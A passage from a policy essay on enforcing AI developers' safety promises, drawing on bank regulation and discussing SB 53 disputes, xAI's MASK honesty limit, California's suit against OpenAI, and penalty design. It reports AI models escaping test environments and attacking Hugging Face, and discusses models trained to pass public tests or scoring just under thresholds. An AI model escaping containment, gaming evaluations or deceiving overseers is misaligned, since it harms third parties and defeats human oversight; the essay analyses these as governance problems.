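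American regulators proposed their version in 2023, but banks fiercely opposed it and the regulators formally withdrew it in March 2026 (Freshfields, *Basel III Endgame, Take Two*). Their new proposal goes further than a floor in one respect, because it would stop banks with at least $700 billion in assets from using their own models for credit risk (Orrick, 2026). Banks could still use models for trading risk, but supervisors would have to approve them one trading desk at a time (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). The regulators rejected an output floor for trading risk in the new proposal (Mondaq, *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*).

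For credit risk, the change may matter less than it seems. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*, the rules that the proposal would replace already make the largest American banks calculate capital with both their own models and the standard method, then use the stricter result. A bank's model can therefore raise its requirement but can't lower it below the standard one, so the bank has much less to gain from a low estimate.

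### Which checks would work for AI

An AI developer's test results play a similar role to a bank's estimates of default probability. If a test shows that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer has to add expensive safeguards or delay the release, so a lower result saves it money. The developer also has more freedom than a bank, because it usually chooses the test, sets the threshold and reports the result. In the US and EU, it doesn't need approval for its choice of either test or threshold.

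The bank studies suggest that a regulator should look hardest when a low result is worth the most to the company, though they don't show that AI developers understate danger. Low results were worth the most to banks when capital was short, and they might be worth the most to a developer when a model scores just below a threshold shortly before an important release.

The largest difference is that AI has nothing equivalent to a record of defaults. Suppose one expert thinks each developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and another thinks the chance is 1 per cent. With twelve developers and independent risks, the probability of five years without a catastrophe would be about 94 per cent if the first expert is right and 55 per cent if the second is. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence for the first expert's estimate, and waiting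 for better data would mean accepting the risk in the meantime.

A regulator could still back-test smaller predictions. Before a release, a developer could list 20 abilities relevant to its safety case and set a limit for each, with 95 per cent confidence that users won't get the model to exceed it within six months. One miss would be normal, but if the predictions are independent, four or more misses would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. The regulator would then have good reason to think the developer's tests were too easy. A good record on ordinary abilities wouldn't prove that the developer judges catastrophic ones well. People who discover a dangerous ability may also keep it secret.

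The common tests used for banks can be adapted for AI developers. Banks can estimate the risk of the same borrower, but developers normally test different models, so a low result may mean that a model really is safer. A regulator could give every developer's testing team the same model and ask whether it crosses each threshold. If eleven teams conclude that it could help a novice make a weapon and one doesn't, the regulator should examine that team's methods. Developers might be more careful in this exercise than with their own products, so the regulator would also need to check some of their results for those products.

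The most direct check is for government officials to repeat a sample of the developer's tests, as the engineers in Gujarat did with auditors' readings. Officials would also add harder tests, because repeating a test that was too easy would only reproduce the developer's result. If the developer and the regulator later disagreed about the model's risk level, they would at least have two sets of measurements to compare.

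Reruns can lose their value if the developer knows the questions. Behn and colleagues doubted that models built by supervisors would have solved the banks' problem, because a bank would adapt its lending to whatever model set its capital requirements. A developer could similarly train a model to refuse the questions in a public test while it still gives unsafe answers to others. The regulator would need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

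An output floor for AI would require some safeguards even when a developer's own tests found no danger. The regulator could base it on something easier to verify than catastrophic risk, such as the computing power used in training or the results of a common test. For example, every model above a certain size might need protection against theft and a filter for weapons requests. Such a rule would burden some safe models unnecessarily and could miss a small but dangerous one. Banking regulators can set their floor at 72.5 per cent of the result of a standard formula. AI has no equivalent formula, so its regulator would have to choose the minimum safeguards directly.

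## Proving and penalising a breach

Rerunning a developer's tests can show that its safeguards are weak. To impose a penalty, the state must also prove that the developer broke a rule, and in California the developer wrote most of the rules.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside team will test every "major" model for ten days, then releases a model after four days of testing. The state has to show that the model was major. It also has to show how long the testing lasted, mostly from records that the developer holds. If the developer told the public that it always follows its framework, the state can argue that this statement was misleading. That may be easier to prove, because a court would consider what the public understood, regardless of what the drafters meant by "major".

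Braithwaite expected company-written rules to be precise enough to make a breach obvious. Most of the AI disputes so far have been about what the developer's words meant.

| Kind of dispute | Example | Developer's likely defence | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open breach | The limit is 50 per cent and the model scores 72 | The limit didn't apply to this model | The test result and the release date |
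| Convenient interpretation | The developer reads an extra condition into a clause | The wording was ambiguous | Drafts and messages from before the release |
| Parallel documents | The developer rates a model under one policy but not under the other | Both policies cover the same practices | Internal ratings under each policy |
| Late publication | The framework appears months after the deadline | The text wasn't ready | Dates |
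| Avoiding a threshold | The model scores 49 per cent against a limit of 50 | The model is within the limit | A repeat test with new questions |

### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, according to its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the rating was correct but couldn't rule it out, so it was "activating the associated safeguards".

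OpenAI's Preparedness Framework links several safeguards to a High rating. Some deal with misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, the campaign group that Gallagher works for, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had used the safety report to clarify it. The model hadn't shown long-range autonomy in the company's tests, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

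Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release, and that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for autonomous work.

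OpenAI knows best what its drafters intended, but it also had a reason to prefer the reading that let it release the model. In contract disputes, courts often read an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it, but when the state seeks a penalty, they tend to resolve ambiguity in the defendant's favour. Both approaches could apply when the state tries to fine a developer for breaching a safety framework that the developer wrote. A legislature could settle the matter by making ambiguity count against the developer, or by requiring developers to publish any new interpretation before they rely on it.

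Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and used substitute tests. OpenAI added safeguards because it was uncertain about hacking, but left some out despite its uncertainty about autonomy. The framework may allow this, and the substitute tests provide some evidence about autonomy. But if OpenAI had applied its "cannot rule out" approach to autonomy too, it might well have needed the disputed safeguards.

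The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek its penalty, so the Midas Project couldn't take the question to court under that law.

### Whether a model had become "Critical"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack raised the question of whether the models had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity rating in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

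A model earns that rating if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised that if a model reached this level, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, asked several critics whether the models qualified for a Critical rating. Calvin thought the unreleased one appeared to. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the policy suggested the same, but he also offered an argument for OpenAI. The policy refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and those involved in the attack may not have included the most severe kinds. This argument applies only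 to the first route to the rating. Under the second, the two sides would have to argue about how new the attack was and how well Hugging Face had defended itself.

OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It called the incident unprecedented and said it was reviewing it with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. A company can reasonably want to investigate before it gives a model its most serious rating, but if the halt begins only once it assigns that rating, it can keep developing the model while it investigates. A stricter clause would stop development as soon as there was credible evidence of a Critical ability, and let it resume if the review found otherwise.

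The critics also returned to the February dispute. The models in the July incident had reportedly worked on their own for days, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that its newer models lack long-range autonomy, as it had argued about GPT-5.3-Codex. The incident isn't evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex itself, which was an older model.

The legal status of the promise to halt is uncertain too. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as binding under SB 53, but in July she described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. Between those statements, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. If that replaced the Preparedness Framework under SB 53, California may have been able to enforce the promise to halt in February but not in July, even though OpenAI hadn't withdrawn it.

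### The missing risk levels

The Midas Project made another complaint in September, this time about the Frontier Governance Framework itself. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of a report in Fortune, describes the framework as requiring OpenAI to assess each new model for four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each risk should get a level from one to three, and the level determines the safeguards. (For manipulation, OpenAI had set no tiers.)

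The Midas Project found no such levels in the documents for GPT-5.6 preview, released in June, GPT-5.6, released in July, or GPT-6 Astra, released in September. OpenAI replied that it complied with California law and published its risk assessments in its safety reports. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the basis of its approach to the most severe risks. It said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how those practices meet legal requirements.

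OpenAI could have assigned the levels without publishing them. The attorney general could find out by asking for the levels and when staff assigned them. If staff assigned them before each release, OpenAI kept its promise to do so. The state could still argue that OpenAI published too little, because SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new model to summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. The breach would be much clearer if nobody had assigned any levels.

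OpenAI could also argue that its existing ratings amount to the same thing. It rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, for example, which a reader could reasonably treat as equivalent to the framework's top level. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no separate rating for it. OpenAI's documents for Astra discuss whether people can control the model and describe a system that monitors for misaligned behaviour in real time. This shows that the company didn't ignore the risk, but an outsider can't tell whether these are the safeguards its legal framework requires for a model like Astra.

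The Critical rating for Astra also doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise to halt development. The promise lets work resume once the company has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI could have specified them before the release. A regulator would want to know when the company first had evidence that Astra was Critical, when it specified the safeguards, and what its developers did in the meantime.

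### Disputes about Google, xAI and Anthropic

In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had carried out more safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

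A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. The timing suggests this, but only Google's records could confirm it. The test scores are also an imperfect comparison, because a mode designed for hard problems would probably beat the ordinary model even without an update. If Google ran the extra evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise and only failed to publish the results.

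The xAI case is closer to an open breach. In August 2025 the company published a framework that ruled out deploying a model if it lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. The company argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model may be greater when it can act for its users, as coding models often do. If the framework made no exception for coding models, the score and the release date would be enough to show that xAI broke its own rule. The release came before SB 53 took effect, so California couldn't have fined the company under that law.

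xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. A score that close could be luck, real improvement or training aimed at the test. If the test had 1,000 independent questions, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, so the model's true rate could be above 50 per cent. A new set of questions would help to show whether the model had become more honest or had only learned the test.

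Late publication is the easiest failure to prove. Under the Seoul commitments, xAI had to publish a framework by February 2025. It published a draft that month, which Gallagher describes as mostly placeholders, and a fuller version six months later. A company can meet a deadline without committing itself by publishing an almost empty document, so a law needs to define what counts as a complete framework.

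Anthropic's case may not involve a breach. Prosecutors can do little when a developer follows a weak framework, and Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the thin one it wrote for California.

### Who finds the evidence

SB 53 doesn't require outside audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had included them in the earlier bill that the governor vetoed. Without auditors, the state learns about breaches mainly from the developers, their employees and outsiders who read the published documents.

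Employees can see things that outsiders can't, such as whether a team skipped a test. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, and makes large developers set up an anonymous internal channel for reports. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A sales engineer who learned that the company had released a model without a promised safeguard might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

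Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most incidents that meet the definition involve physical harm or a catastrophe. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls can also qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers might therefore not have to report an attack on another company's computers that hurts nobody.

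In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. The proposal was useful to OpenAI because it implied that the existing law didn't require such monitoring, but it would also make future failures easier to punish, at OpenAI and at its competitors.

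Campaign groups have found most of the publicly disputed breaches so far, and they aren't neutral. Encode helped draft SB 53, and both Encode and the Midas Project had opposed OpenAI's plans to become a for-profit company. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed both groups for their communications about the company and its critics. Calvin called this intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the subpoenas were part of the company's legal dispute with Elon Musk and were meant to find out whether competitors were backing the groups (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). Whatever the motive, a small organisation may hesitate to accuse a developer if it expects large legal bills. A state that relies on such groups needs staff who can check their claims and look for breaches themselves.

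### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation and then subpoenaed the company in the autumn. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he said that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release.

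The front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The Civil Code section lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a large number of people.

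The state could still use SB 53 in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a breach of another law as an "unlawful" practice. But the main allegations don't depend on SB 53. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the unfair competition claim covers misleading statements about safety and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The nuisance claim is that unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs the social value of such testing.

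OpenAI's own rules matter mainly to the allegation of deception. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that its agents had already escaped. To win on this point, the state needs to show that the assurances were misleading, without having to prove that OpenAI broke a particular clause of its SB 53 framework.

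The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state complains that the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

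OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer had found. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

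Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into systems without permission, so the complaint that OpenAI is being singled out has some merit. It is a better defence against the nuisance claim than against the deception claim. Similar incidents at other companies may show that nobody yet knows how to contain these models reliably, but they don't make OpenAI's assurances to the public more accurate.

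The consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits have also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies together under the same Unfair Competition Law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the four groups ask for court orders, not money.

### Why the state may have preferred older laws

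Bonta hasn't explained why SB 53 isn't among the laws listed on the front page, but it would have been awkward to use. The law deals with catastrophic risk, and the July attack fell far short of its definition of a catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that its framework didn't cover an incident of this size. It could also rely on the law's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. If the state overcame both arguments, the penalty under SB 53 would be a fine.

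The older laws offer more. California wants court orders to change how OpenAI works, the return of money or property that the company gained unfairly, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The size of the penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both named defendants, the total would be:

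80 incidents × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000

If the court instead counted each customer who received a misleading statement, the penalty for 100,000 customers would be $250 million for each defendant. Courts have sometimes counted this way. In 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants.

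Florida used a similar law in June 2026 to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The state is seeking up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). The case concerns harm to users, including children, rather than catastrophic risk, but it also relies on a difference between what a company promised and what it did.

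A state can use deception law without any AI statute. Deception law also covers blog posts, interviews and voluntary policies, so a developer can't escape it by moving a promise out of its legal framework. But it gives developers a reason to say less, because a developer that never described its test environment couldn't have misled anyone about it. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what the developer promised, but the state has to persuade a court that dangerous testing counts as a nuisance.

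California seems to want more direct rules. Two days after Bonta sued, the state published recommendations for new legislation with safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

### When a breach pays

In Braithwaite's argument about penalties, a company that cares only about money will break a rule when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of paying multiplied by the amount.

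Suppose a developer can earn $50 million by skipping a promised test and releasing a model 30 days early. The developer has an annual turnover of $30 billion and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of having to pay a penalty.

| Penalty | Amount | Expected cost | Expected result of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million once | $1 million | $0.5 million | Gains $49.5 million |
| $1 million a day for 30 days | $30 million | $15 million | Gains $35 million |
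| 3 per cent of turnover | $900 million | $450 million | Loses $400 million |

The three rows resemble the maximum penalties under SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the EU's AI Act, in that order. Neither of the two smaller penalties would deter this developer, even if it were certain to pay. The penalty based on turnover would deter it if the chance of paying were above about 5.6 per cent.

The number of violations could change the result under SB 53. If the state could prove that skipping the test broke 100 separate promises, the expected fine would be 0.5 × $100 million, or $50 million, which equals the gain. But a court might treat one early release as a single violation. Legislators could avoid this dispute by setting the penalty per day or as a share of turnover.

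Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum fine with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation and concludes that it does little to deter. It is better to compare the fine with what the company gains from the breach. A $1 million fine could be enough to make a large company publish a document on time, because publishing late saves it very little, but it is far too small to deter a breach that brings in $50 million.

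A high maximum fine can also overstate the likely penalty, because a regulator that is allowed to fine a developer 3 per cent of turnover may choose 0.3 per cent for a first breach. The expected cost in the example would then be 0.5 × $90 million, or $45 million, and breaking the rule would again be profitable. Regulators may also hesitate to impose a very large fine over an honest disagreement about wording. A law could reserve the largest fines for developers that knew they were breaking a promise or hid the evidence, and set smaller ones for mistakes that developers reported themselves.

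### Lost customers, court orders and suspensions

Bad publicity adds to the cost of a breach. If the developer in the example thought there was a 50 per cent chance of losing customers worth 1 per cent of its turnover, the expected loss would be 0.5 × $300 million, or $150 million. That is far more than the expected fine in California. Few customers will leave over an argument about the words "in conjunction with", but an attack on another company is easy to understand. The fear of bad publicity therefore discourages breaches that lead to visible accidents much more than breaches that only increase the chance of one.

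Taking away the profits isn't enough by itself. With a 50 per cent chance of losing the $50 million, the developer still expects to keep $25 million. To remove the incentive, the court would have to add a fine of at least $50 million:

0.5 × ($50 million + $50 million) = $50 million

A suspension deters a breach in a similar way to a fine. If the model earns the same amount every day, a 50 per cent chance of a 60-day suspension would cancel out the benefit of releasing it 30 days early. A 30-day suspension with the same chance would cancel only half of that benefit. A suspension also stops the danger while it lasts, which a fine doesn't. But it can hurt customers who depend on the model, so a court may be reluctant to order one unless the danger is serious.

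A court order to change a company's practices can be more precise. A judge could require OpenAI to keep records of every escape, report to the state each month and let an outside team inspect its test environment. If the company disobeyed, the state would have to prove only that it had broken the order. The order would also use the court's wording instead of the company's, which would prevent another argument about what the company had meant.

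### The European Commission's powers

The EU's frontier model duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face less than two weeks before that date. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a developer for intentionally or negligently breaching the act. It can also fine a developer for withholding requested information, supplying misleading information, refusing access to a model for evaluation, or ignoring a request to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. California had to sue before a court could consider its complaint that OpenAI had given incomplete answers. The Commission could fine a developer for incomplete or misleading answers without first proving that the developer's testing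 was unsafe.

A European case would also depend less on the wording of the developer's framework, because the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk applies whatever the developer has promised. If a developer argued that a safeguard applied only to models with long-range autonomy, the Commission could accept that reading and still conclude that the model needed the safeguard. The framework would remain useful evidence of which dangers the developer had recognised and what it thought it should do about them.

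The Commission still has to prove its case, and a developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The act's requirements are broad, so the two sides could spend years arguing about whether a developer had done enough. A precise promise in the framework would make the case easier to prove, so developers in Europe have some of the same reasons to write vaguely as those in California. But in Europe a vague framework can itself be evidence that the developer has failed to manage the risk.
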